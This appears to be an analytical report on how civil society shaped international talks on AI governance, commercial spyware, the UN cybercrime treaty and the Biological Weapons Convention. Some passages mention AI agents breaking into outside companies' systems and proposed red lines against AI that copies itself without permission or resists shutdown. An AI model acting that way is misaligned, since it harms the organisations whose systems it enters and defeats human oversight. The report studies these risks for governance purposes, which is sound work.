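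The UN's panel works under similar limits. Its members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio is one of its co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the panel presented preliminary findings in Geneva in July 2026, including a warning that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the panel also covered deepfake sexual abuse, bias and AI's environmental costs, and found that governance is still largely voluntary and concentrated in companies.

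Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay co-led the Dialogue's safety theme, and both think this evidence has too little effect on the diplomats. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and advocacy groups. Their article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) describes scientists and diplomats as working on separate tracks with "no structured way to talk to one another". That is slightly overstated, since the panel presents its report at the Dialogue and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. But the resolution doesn't give the panel the formal role that Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want in the governments' consultations for 2027. In November the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested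 that the new co-chairs use the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for those consultations.

Severe risks returned to the diplomatic agenda in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems and several chief executives called for slower development. Bengio briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for incident reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support. If governments adopt a reporting system, Bengio could claim some of the credit, but the companies, which have considerably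 more money, made the same request to the same audience.

### Red lines

An AI red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments would prohibit everywhere. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for such prohibitions, began in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. Its supporters asked governments to reach an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments will not meet for the UN's second Dialogue until May 2027, after that deadline.

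The campaign offered examples of possible red lines rather than a finished list. Some come from the human rights tradition, such as bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. Others concern severe risks, such as AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. The five coalitions' list of July 2026 overlaps with it:

| Possible red line | Red lines campaign | Five coalitions |
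|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Yes | Yes, if biometric |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes, if it harms people |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative design | Not among its examples | Yes |
| AI that copies itself without permission | Yes | Not among its examples |
| AI that people cannot shut down | Yes | Not among its examples |

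Rights groups and groups concerned with catastrophic risk agree on more than their public arguments suggest. Both want checks before harm occurs and don't want companies to be the only judges of their own products. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora would allow new systems on the market only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. The five coalitions want common benchmarks based on human rights law instead of tests that vendors control. Digital rights groups have long shared Bengio's concern about concentrated power. At the Global Network Initiative's meeting in Geneva, participants discussed red lines and a "principle of controllability", which also fits concerns about loss of control.

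The coalitions and the groups concerned with catastrophic risk differ over how to decide what to prohibit. The coalitions ask whether a use can be lawful, necessary and proportionate under human rights law. A court can apply that test to biometric surveillance today, but it works less well for a model that might escape its developers' control, because nobody may have suffered a violation yet and what matters is what the model can do. The groups concerned with catastrophic risk therefore favour technical thresholds, which are harder to draft and need constant testing. A treaty could contain both kinds of rule, but negotiators might well settle the easier one and postpone the other.

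The two camps also compete for limited attention. At Bletchley, rights and labour groups objected that speculation about the future was drawing attention away from harms people already suffered. After Paris and New Delhi, frontier safety groups had reason to complain that their subject had slipped down the agenda. By 2026 neither camp was doing especially well. Aneja and Gupta observe that the Geneva Dialogue placed AI opportunities and gaps in capacity ahead of both safety and human rights, and they dispute the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. Many developing countries would defend that order, because their lack of computing power and skills is also an urgent problem.

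Some governments have accepted in principle that certain uses of AI should be prohibited, but they have not agreed on which ones. The Council of Europe treaty requires governments to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on uses that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In a 2024 resolution, the General Assembly called on states to avoid AI systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law. The coalitions cited that resolution and asked the co-chairs to add specific cases. One of these, AI that enables lethal force, conflicts with the Dialogue's limit to non-military matters.

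The campaign has gained some influential allies. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). At the Security Council meeting, Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as his example of a narrow agreement. A treaty already bans the weapons themselves, so the practical value of such an agreement would depend on whether it also required governments or companies to test models and restrict the dangerous ones.

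### A dialogue without a negotiated text

Civil society groups were among those who argued for a Dialogue in which governments would not bargain over wording. The seven groups wrote in April 2025 that governments should not use it to regulate AI through "intergovernmental negotiated outcomes". Global Partners Digital took a similar position that June, and ICC reasoned that participants could then compare experience instead of arguing about text. The May draft, by contrast, had called for the General Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance. Governments dropped the declaration but later added the consultations on "common understandings" for 2027.

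On the favourable reading, people can be frank because there is no text to negotiate. A minister can admit that her country does not know how to test a frontier model, and this won't weaken its position in a dispute over wording. A small state can take part without a team of lawyers. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora say that 170 countries found some common ground in a year of conflict over trade and security. Chatham House thinks the Dialogue could help countries agree on terminology, risk categories and incident reports, all of which are useful without a treaty. It adds that the process cannot bind the United States or China.

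Aneja and Gupta take a less favourable view, arguing that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They want future Dialogues to separate questions that need more debate from those ready for obligations such as mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. The groups that opposed negotiated outcomes in 2025 took quite a different position, although they were mainly worried about governments negotiating alone.

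The record from Geneva only modestly supports the claim of frankness. Most governments read prepared statements, and *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars published on EJIL: Talk!, warns that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". It found no mention of human rights in the statements of the G77 and China, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The co-chairs nevertheless listed human rights as an area of emerging convergence, and no delegation had to say whether it agreed because there was no text to approve.

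If governments produce common understandings in the consultations for 2027, civil society groups will finally have a document they can check for their proposals. Without a seat in the consultations, they will need a friendly delegation to get any wording on red lines into it.

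## Surveillance: spyware investigations and the commitments governments made

Advocacy groups mostly offered governments arguments and wording in the AI talks. In the spyware talks, they also had evidence that no government had published, such as the infections on phones in Serbia. Most of what the public knows about spyware targets comes from investigators outside government.

### How investigators find spyware on a phone

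An investigation often begins when Apple or WhatsApp warns someone of a possible attack. That person gives investigators a backup or diagnostic files from their phone, and the investigators look for traces that match earlier cases. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) explains how Amnesty's technical team, the Security Lab, did this for Pegasus.

An iPhone keeps a database of how much mobile data each program uses. Pegasus ran under names that resembled those of Apple's system programs, and some of these names stayed in the database after the spyware was gone. Investigators compare the times of these entries with other records on the phone. If the browser jumped from an ordinary website to a domain known for attacks, and a program with one of these names started within seconds, they have evidence of the infection and its probable route.

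In a statement quoted by The Wire, an Indian news site, Citizen Lab said it trusts these names because its researchers had never seen them in a harmless context, only on phones that they were already highly confident Pegasus had infected. The database has entries only for times when the phone was using mobile data, so an infection may have lasted longer than the entries show.

This reasoning depends on a library of earlier cases, so a mistake in one of them could spread to later cases. A check by a second laboratory reduces the risk. For its *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021), Citizen Lab received backups of several phones and a separate note on Amnesty's methods, and it found the methods sound.

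Investigators trace the spyware's customers partly by identifying the servers that infected phones contact and searching the internet for others with the same unusual configuration. Citizen Lab identified Pegasus in up to 45 countries in 2018, according to the Munk School's *Media Summary for Citizen Lab’s peer review of Amnesty investigation*. To work out which government was responsible for an attack, researchers look at who the targets were and who would want to watch them. NSO Group says it sells Pegasus only to governments, which narrows the list of suspects. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a government can deny responsibility without opening its records.

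A clean result doesn't prove that a phone was safe, because Android phones keep fewer useful records and many people replace their phones before anyone examines them. Amnesty published its software and the traces it looks for so that others could repeat the work, but NSO can also use this information to try to remove those traces from later versions of its spyware.

### What the Pegasus Project reported

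According to Amnesty International, more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations began publishing the Pegasus Project in July 2021, with technical support from Amnesty's Security Lab. Forbidden Stories, a French non-profit that continues the work of threatened journalists, coordinated the project. The journalists started from a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, which they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets.

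A number could be on the list without anyone having attacked the phone, so the Security Lab examined 67 phones. It found traces of Pegasus on 37, with signs of a successful infection on 23 and signs of an attempt on 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive. The 55 percent share with traces can't be applied to the whole list, because the lab tested only about one phone for every 750 numbers, and only phones whose owners agreed.

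The project's best-supported finding was that Pegasus had reached the phones of journalists and human rights defenders in several countries. NSO had claimed that customers used it only to "investigate terrorism and crime". After the forensic results, anyone defending the company had to argue that these cases were exceptions or that the laboratories were wrong.

### What else pushed governments to act

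In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on an export blacklist, saying that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists, activists and officials. The timing suggests that the investigations influenced the decision. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, credits Citizen Lab and Amnesty with putting the abuse of spyware beyond dispute.

But governments also had their own officials to protect. Freedom House's *How the Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* lists members of the European Parliament, British officials and American diplomats among the targets of spyware. President Macron's phone number was on the Pegasus Project's list. In 2022 Citizen Lab disclosed that it had warned the British government of suspected infections in the prime minister's office and the Foreign Office. So France and Britain, which later started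 the Pall Mall Process, both had reason to think someone had tried to spy on their leaders.

This probably explains their interest better than concern for activists does, but the warning came partly from civil society. The British government might have discovered the suspected infections without Citizen Lab, though perhaps much later. It had its own sources on the wider spyware market, and British intelligence publicly warned in 2023 that the trade threatened journalists, dissidents and foreign officials.

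American sanctions showed other governments what they could do about spyware. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two people and five entities connected with Intellexa, a group of spyware companies. The State Department restricted visas for people who profit from the misuse of spyware, and a 2023 executive order had already limited federal purchases of spyware. Freedom House notes that governments rely on outside research for such cases, including maps of who supplies whom. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) provides one such map. However, sanctions are easy to reverse. By January 2026 the United States had lifted its sanctions on Intellexa executives, according to *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026).

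WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users, and Citizen Lab helped to identify the journalists and activists among them. In May 2025, a month after governments agreed on the Pall Mall code of practice, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in damages. The verdict can't have led to the code, but six years of litigation had kept the evidence in public view. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, an order the company can't ignore as easily as a voluntary code.

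### From the launch in London to a code for states

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London on 6 February 2024. Governments and outside groups had already tried partial measures. Chatham House mentions a 2023 code on export controls, which the United States and 24 other states supported, and a plan for "taming the cyber mercenary market" from a working group of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation.

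From August to October 2024 the two governments consulted states, companies, civil society and researchers. In January 2025 they published the answers, summarised by theme, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025). The organisers describe this summary on the code's official page as the basis for the negotiations. Participants then edited the text with tracked changes, as The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* reports. Negotiators therefore had outsiders' ideas from the start, though states decided which to keep.

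The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) reports that 45 states and international organisations attended the Paris conference of 3 and 4 April 2025, where governments presented the code. Twenty-one states signed it at first. Romania, the United States, Finland, South Korea, Latvia and Belgium joined over the next six months, and the total was still 27 in November 2026.

The supporters include Hungary, Greece and Poland, where governments have faced spyware scandals. Italy signed about two months after an activist group and a journalist there learned that spyware had targeted them. An Italian official reportedly admitted that the intelligence services had authorised some of this surveillance. Signatures from such countries are useful if the code changes their behaviour, but they may also show that signing requires little of a government. Israel, which decides where NSO may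 export Pegasus, has not joined. Neither has Serbia, where investigators have repeatedly found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists.

### What outsiders wanted and what the code contains

The organisers summarised proposals by theme, which makes it hard to trace one organisation's proposal through to the code, but outsiders also stated their demands in public. The code came closest to those demands on oversight. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, asked in its comments on the draft for impartial, independent oversight bodies that employ technical experts. In the final code of the Pall Mall Process, governments commit to review by a court or another authority with "guarantees of independence, impartiality, and effectiveness" and, as far as possible, to giving these bodies enough resources to understand the technology. These commitments closely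 match the request, although the draft may already have contained some of them.

The code's wording on legal limits is weaker. It says oversight "may" incorporate principles such as necessity and proportionality. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, argues in Just Security's *One Step Forward?* that governments should use spyware only as a last resort and under strict judicial control. Freedom House objects to a similar passage, in which governments will base decisions to use these tools on "nationally determined principles", which lets each country set its own standard.

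Governments agreed to explore "appropriate" transparency about exports, purchases and use of spyware, while protecting commercial, police and national security secrets. Those exceptions could cover most of what an investigator wants to know, such as which agency bought which product. The governments also agreed to look for ways to protect independent researchers from "intimidatory litigation". A small laboratory could spend its whole budget defending itself against a lawsuit from one spyware company.

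Victims gained the least from the commitments. Governments promised procedures for redress "where necessary", better support, and security advice for people at high risk. They did not promise to notify people targeted by spyware, although the Tech Accord had asked for a system to do so. People who don't know their devices were infected can't seek a remedy. In CyberScoop's *Cyber experts offer lukewarm praise for voluntary code*, Elina Castillo Jiménez of Amnesty's Security Lab called the support for victims one of the final text's disappointments.

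| Subject | What outsiders wanted | What governments wrote in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | Independence and technical staff | Independent review, with resources as far as possible | Mostly met |
| Legal limits | Use only as a last resort, under judicial control | Oversight that "may" include necessity and proportionality | Mostly unmet |
| Transparency | Detailed records of incidents and a standard format for reporting | "Appropriate" openness, with broad exceptions | Partly met at best |
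| Notice to victims | A system to inform targets | Advice, and possible ways for people to report concerns | Unmet |
| Security research | Recognition of legitimate hacking | National policies on legitimate testing and research | Mostly met |
| Sales of spyware | An immediate moratorium | Acceptance that the tools have legitimate uses | Rejected |

Companies and security professionals did better than human rights groups. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law claims that the code's wording on security testing "directly reflects" the efforts of its Hacking Policy Council, which represents companies and researchers who look for security flaws. This is plausible, because the code includes the activities the council wanted to protect, such as paid searches for software flaws. But governments use such services themselves, so they had their own reason to protect them. The code also leaves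 out some things the council wanted, such as a requirement that governments tell software makers when they buy an undisclosed flaw.

The moratorium was a much larger request. In Access Now's *Secret surveillance*, journalists, experts and advocacy groups had called for an immediate halt to sales and transfers, and the organisation's lawyer Natalia Krapiva said that the technology was "not safe in any hands". Britain's cyber security agency, however, describes commercial intrusion tools as essential to many countries' work against serious crime and national security threats, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. Because the organisers held that position, outside arguments were unlikely to produce a ban, however good they were.

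Ní Aoláin worries that the code makes spyware seem normal. Governments that once avoided admitting they used it now endorse rules for using it responsibly. Defenders of the code say that around 100 countries have already bought such tools, according to British intelligence, and won't give them up just because activists ask. A code at least gives critics a written promise they can cite. Krapiva was also sceptical of the voluntary approach, but called the process the only multilateral effort available.

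Critics can use the promises only if someone checks them. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, a think tank, said in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) that without an accountability mechanism the code is a declaration of intent. She also thought that governments with weaker intelligence services were unlikely to accept such a mechanism. Freedom House suggested that civil society and academics meet the authorities every quarter to review progress. France and Britain hold quarterly workshops on the code, but these are for the governments that signed it.

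### NSO and the open consultation

On 7 January 2026 NSO published a "transparency report" that presented its engagement with the Pall Mall Process as evidence of responsible conduct. French and British officials told The Record that they had not invited the company (*Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*). A British official said that responding to the consultation was neither participation in the process nor a sign of compliance. The invitation to the 2024 consultation had already carried a similar warning.

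In April 2025, NSO's spokesman told CyberScoop that the company had attended virtual meetings and supplied recommendations, which he said the organisers had incorporated into "the report". If he meant the consultation summary, their inclusion shows little influence, because the summary was meant to record what people had said.

Civil society organisations thought the episode revealed a flaw in the consultation's design. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab wanted the organisers to disqualify NSO for abusing the process. Castillo Jiménez said companies with NSO's record should stay out until they had shown they were committed to reform, and Rand Hammoud of Access Now asked for clear criteria for which companies could take part.

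Other participants wanted the worst offenders to take part, because their behaviour has to change. The large technology and security firms at the London launch were not the companies whose products had been linked to abuses, and consulting only respectable firms reveals little about the others. Paulus had warned in 2025 that drawing a sharp line between responsible and irresponsible companies might drive some of them underground.

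The public does not seem to have learned much from NSO's contribution. The company's earlier transparency reports had included figures on customers it had refused or dropped because of abuse, but the 2026 report had none. NSO gained something to show investors and potential customers, who might never read the officials' denials. On this evidence, the open consultation helped NSO's publicity more than its legal position, as there is no sign that it obtained a particular concession in the code.

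The organisers could have reduced that benefit by publishing each company's submission and forbidding companies to advertise their involvement. Outsiders could then have compared NSO's advice with its conduct. Written evidence from a company with a bad record is useful even when its presence at a meeting would be embarrassing, so the rules for submissions can differ from those for invitations.

By July 2026 the organisers had become stricter. Diplomatic sources told Panagiotopoulos that the process would not consult companies that were under sanctions, restricted for irresponsible conduct, or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. This rule resembles what Hammoud had asked for, and the January complaints may have contributed to it. But a rule described by anonymous diplomats is harder to enforce than a published one. The rule also depends partly on sanctions that governments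 can lift, as the United States did for the Intellexa executives.

### Guidelines for the industry

The consultation on rules for companies began in late 2025 and drew 68 responses, 27 of them (40 percent) from private industry. techUK (2025), a British trade association, called it a "private consultation" in an invitation seeking the views of people who find and exploit software flaws. Ní Aoláin complained that the process was moving quickly without substantive engagement from human rights experts or civil society, who always seemed to join "at the last minute". Diplomats replied that international demand for action had left everyone little time.

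While governments were drafting the guidelines, participants at a security conference in Washington discussed how strict to make them. CyberScoop's *Industry, government, nonprofits weigh voluntary rules for commercial hacking tools* reports that an unnamed government representative raised the possibility of making vendors responsible for a kill switch, a way to disable a customer's spyware remotely. The official also worried that companies might use the rules to "launder irresponsible behavior". Some participants thought strict rules would put vendors off, and one said nothing so far made vendors want to comply.

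Governments finished the guidelines on 11 November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that, under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies need only "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure will have to come from governments that buy the tools or license their export.

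Krapiva told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that civil society had asked for mandatory kill switches, more transparency and stronger checks on customers. It did not get these in the form it wanted. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre, an advocacy organisation, said the guidelines fell short and called for binding conditions on government purchases.

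Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that the text had become more balanced during the negotiations, moving from an emphasis on national security and proliferation toward more attention to human rights. This shift is a better sign of civil society influence than the kill switch, which a government official had also raised. But Pytlak did not say who caused the shift, and states with strong human rights policies could have wanted it anyway.

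Only 14 of the 43 countries at the November conference endorsed the guidelines. At least 13 of the 27 countries that had supported the code for states did not, and it is unclear why. The United States did, which matters because it is a large buyer and the government whose sanctions companies fear most. Pytlak added that there was still no clear way to track what countries were doing under either document.

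### The UN cybercrime convention

In the negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention, civil society groups were often trying to stop governments from giving themselves new powers, whereas in the Pall Mall Process they wanted governments to promise more. Russia proposed the treaty, and the General Assembly agreed in 2019 to negotiate it. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other advocacy groups feared that authoritarian governments would use it to obtain evidence against critics abroad. Some opposed having a treaty at all, but those that were accredited still spent more than two years trying to improve it.

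Their first request was a short list of crimes directly involving computers. A compilation of governments' proposals from late 2022 also included offences related to extremism and subversion, which governments could have used against political speech. The chair's draft of mid-2023 dropped these, and the final treaty defines 11 main offences, from unauthorised access to computer systems to the sexual abuse of children online. The groups had campaigned for a narrower list, but so had many Western governments, which were never likely to accept the extremism and subversion offences.

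The groups had less success with the rules on sharing evidence. They wanted cooperation limited to the crimes defined in the treaty. Governments instead agreed to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Some countries punish criticism of the government or same-sex relationships that severely. A government may refuse a request, but doesn't have to, if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex. The treaty has no body to review its decision.

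The human rights clause changed the most between drafts. The November 2023 version only required governments to implement the treaty in line with their existing human rights obligations. Early in 2024, Canada and dozens of other governments proposed adding a paragraph that barred anyone from interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of rights such as free expression and peaceful assembly. In August 2024, Iran asked for a vote to delete the paragraph and lost, with 23 countries in favour, 102 against and 26 abstaining. Advocacy groups had called for stronger protection, so they can claim some of the credit, though they needed Canada to propose the wording and a large majority to defend it.

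The treaty also lists safeguards on police powers, including independent review and the right to an effective remedy. The equivalent clause in the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention on cybercrime does not mention the right to an effective remedy. However, governments apply the new treaty's safeguards in accordance with their own law and only "as appropriate". Rights groups had wanted minimum standards that applied everywhere, including prior approval by a judge. They had also objected to the powers to collect data in real time and intercept communications, which remain in the treaty.

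Security researchers had the narrower concern that a broad offence of unauthorised access could make their work a crime, since they often test systems without the owner's permission. In February 2024 more than 100 of them asked negotiators to require criminal intent and to protect good-faith research. The final text allows but does not oblige countries to require dishonest intent for the access offence. A separate article on prevention recognises the contribution of legitimate security research, but only as far as domestic law permits it, so the recognition doesn't help researchers in countries with strict hacking laws. Microsoft and other technology companies had supported many of the researchers' objections, so civil society's lack of money or contacts doesn't fully explain the outcome.

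The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. More than 70 governments and organisations, including Britain and the EU, signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It had far fewer than 40 ratifications at the end of 2025. Rights groups have therefore turned to national parliaments, which can refuse to ratify it or add safeguards to the laws that implement it. The UN committee is also due to negotiate a protocol that could add more crimes, so groups that kept speech offences out of the treaty may have to make the same case again.

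## Biological weapons: outside experts in a treaty without an inspectorate

Unlike spyware investigators, who had infected phones to examine, outside experts on biological weapons seldom have physical evidence, because no government with a secret weapons programme would let them into its laboratories. They mostly offer governments knowledge of the science and of negotiations going back many years.

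The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It has no list of forbidden germs. Richard Guthrie, an independent analyst based in Britain, explains in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the ban covers anything relevant to the treaty unless a country has it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A vaccine laboratory may legally hold a few vials of anthrax bacteria, but a tonne would be hard to justify. The rule also covers undiscovered pathogens, but checking compliance means judging why a laboratory has something as well as what it has.

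No international inspectorate checks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments spent years negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The chemical weapons treaty has an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors and scientific advisory board, while the biological weapons treaty has a support unit that had three staff in 2017 and gained one post in 2022.

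Accusations are hard to settle because the treaty has no inspectors who could test them. In 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate what it called American military biological activities in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, while three countries voted against and ten abstained. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, describes the abstentions as a protest against Russia's diplomatic manoeuvres. Russia repeated the claims throughout 2023.

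Outside scientists can't replace an inspectorate, but they can supply expertise that the treaty's support unit and smaller delegations lack. The unit has four staff, who cannot follow all of biology, and some delegations have only one person available for most of a meeting. That person may have to take a position on AI-designed viruses in the morning and export licences in the afternoon.

### Statements and a roundtable

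Sixteen non-governmental organisations, including several university centres, spoke in the informal session for outsiders at the 2006 review conference, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *BTWC Review Conference* (2006). The project's *The 2014 Meeting of States Parties* (2014) reports that eight spoke in 2014 and had to shorten their statements for lack of time.

A roundtable on 11 December 2007 gave outsiders a larger role. Six participants held a discussion in the official meeting room, and at least one of them gave prepared remarks and answered governments' questions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Scientists Working Group Chair Addresses Biological Weapons Convention Meeting* (2007) reports that most of the countries at the meeting attended the roundtable. It was the first time non-governmental organisations had dealt directly with delegates on the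 floor. Marie Chevrier, who took part for the center's scientists' group, thought the invitation gave civil society a legitimacy that delegates had not always recognised.

The center had an obvious interest in the event's success, and it mentions no government that changed its position. But the format had a practical advantage over prepared statements, because delegates could ask about what they needed to know instead of relying on a speaker to guess it.

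In December 2017, 19 organisations and 40 individuals, many of them academics, combined their main requests in one statement. Those who disagreed or wanted to add something could still speak briefly afterwards. The text, in The Trench's *BTWC Meeting 2017* (2017), includes detailed proposals on reviewing new science. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) still put non-governmental statements in an informal session. In February 2026, Russia was still objecting to observers' right to address meetings at all.

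Some of the outsiders have been involved longer than most diplomats. James Revill helped to write the 2017 statement while at the University of Sussex, and spoke for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, at a meeting in August 2026. Diplomats change posts every few years. Before 2022, various people and organisations put considerable effort into teaching them how scientific advice works. By February 2026, Guthrie thought, perhaps only a handful of the officials taking part had received that teaching.

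Governments paid for some of this teaching. The Stimson Center's *Art X Civil Society Assistance Catalog* (2020) lists Switzerland, Canada and Japan among the funders of training workshops for diplomats and others in Geneva. In 2020, Germany made a two-year contribution for work on science review, including three workshops, according to UNODA's *Tabletop exercises on Article VII of the BWC*. Such courses need continued funding because new diplomats keep replacing those already trained.

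### The daily reports

Guthrie has written daily reports on the treaty's meetings since 2006. He produces them for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network that non-governmental organisations launched in 2003 because they thought governments were failing to strengthen the ban. Guthrie (2008) described the reports as a way for people outside Geneva to follow the proceedings. By 2014 delegates were reading them too, and copies circulated at the meeting each morning.

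The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) includes a report, dated 18 August, on the first day of that month's session of the Working Group on strengthening the treaty. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marks wording in his draft green if governments have formally agreed on it and yellow if they have agreed informally. He had expected to turn the yellow paragraphs green quickly, as in earlier sessions, but someone objected to the first one.

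The official draft puts disputed proposals in square brackets but shows little of the bargaining behind them. Guthrie reports, for example, that the Netherlands was unlikely to pay into a proposed cooperation fund if the EU could not contribute. He also describes an afternoon meeting so crowded that one delegate had never seen a small group like it. The meeting achieved little, and Meyer closed the day early, telling delegates to go home and think about whether "they want to be serious".

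Official session reports contain almost none of this. The report adopted in December 2025 recorded that the session had taken place and listed the documents submitted (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2025).

Guthrie's account has its own limits. He is solely responsible for the contents, does not name the delegates he talks to, and admits that on 17 August he reached only "a slightly random selection" of them. For the closed groups, he has to rely on what participants tell him or report to the full meeting. His reports, which delegates read over breakfast, also include his opinions, though usually in a separate section.

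In the 18 August report he suggested that the chair could ask diplomats who had led earlier discussions to help find compromises. The next day Meyer divided the disputes among small groups led by diplomats from seven countries. The timing is only weak evidence that the suggestion influenced this decision, because Meyer had already used small groups in February and on 18 August France had proposed sorting the issues into clusters.

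It is unclear who pays for the reports. Neither the 2026 issues nor Guthrie's index of the series names a funder. The Graduate Institute's *BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP)* says that one of the institute's research centres in Geneva hosted the project until 2009, but hosting a project is different from paying an author to attend every session. Readers therefore can't judge how secure the series is. It depends heavily on one person and could end if that person fell ill or retired, or if a grant were lost.

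Several sources could replace parts of the reports. The UN broadcasts public sessions online and publishes automatic transcripts, although one transcript (United Nations, 2026) garbles the number of the draft under discussion. NTI published a short article after the August session, and Lentzos's account of 2023 appeared in a yearbook. Software could summarise the broadcasts overnight, but the summaries would leave out conversations in the corridor. Delegations with only one person available would probably miss the reports most, because in August they could not follow all the groups that met at the same time.

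Governments could fund the series at little cost. The EU already funds events that teach diplomats about science, and the United States has paid for work on responding to biological attacks. But a government funding the series might dislike reports of its own obstruction, so it would be safer for several governments to share the funding.

### A draft that is 93.5 percent agreed

Governments set up the Working Group at their review conference in December 2022 and gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Its mandate included compliance and verification, which the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2023) called a "step change". The group works by consensus. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), in December 2024 Russia halted a plan for a special conference to adopt two parts of the package early: a mechanism for reviewing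 science and another for international cooperation and assistance.

| Session | Share of the draft agreed by the end |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | About half |
| February 2026 | 75 percent |
| August 2026 | 93.5 percent |

The figures for 2026 include wording that governments had agreed only informally. They also make the remaining work look easier than it is, because the unsettled 6.5 percent includes some of the oldest disputes. In August, governments still disagreed about trade sanctions, whether verification should be legally binding, and how much the annual meeting of member countries may decide between review conferences. All the agreed paragraphs are provisional, so if the package fails, no government has to stand by any of them.

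At the start of the August session, Guthrie named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. His own reports show that the United States also objected, both to wording on a fair geographical balance among scientific experts and to letting the cooperation fund take money from anyone except the treaty's parties.

That second dispute matters to civil society. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, circulated by the chair in October 2025, would have invited foundations, universities, non-governmental organisations and companies to observe the fund's steering group, with the right to speak, if they gave at least 20 percent of its target budget. States outside the steering group needed to give only 10 percent. Few advocacy groups could afford either amount. In February some delegates worried that this gave donors too much influence,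 while others feared that donors would give less without that influence. By August there was some support for rewriting the paragraph from scratch.

On the last day of the August session, the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The Working Group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference follows in 2027. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether the work might be better done in a different forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

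### Who would review the science

The proposed science mechanism would have two permanent bodies. Every country could nominate one expert to a large review group, and a smaller committee would then write findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrow questions. This design combines the older models of a small panel of selected experts and a body open to every country.

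The 2017 joint statement makes it possible to compare what outsiders wanted with what governments later drafted.

| Outsiders' request, 2017 | Chair's draft, October 2025 | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reviews of new science | Annual reports | Annual reports agreed, with a five-year compilation for review conferences |
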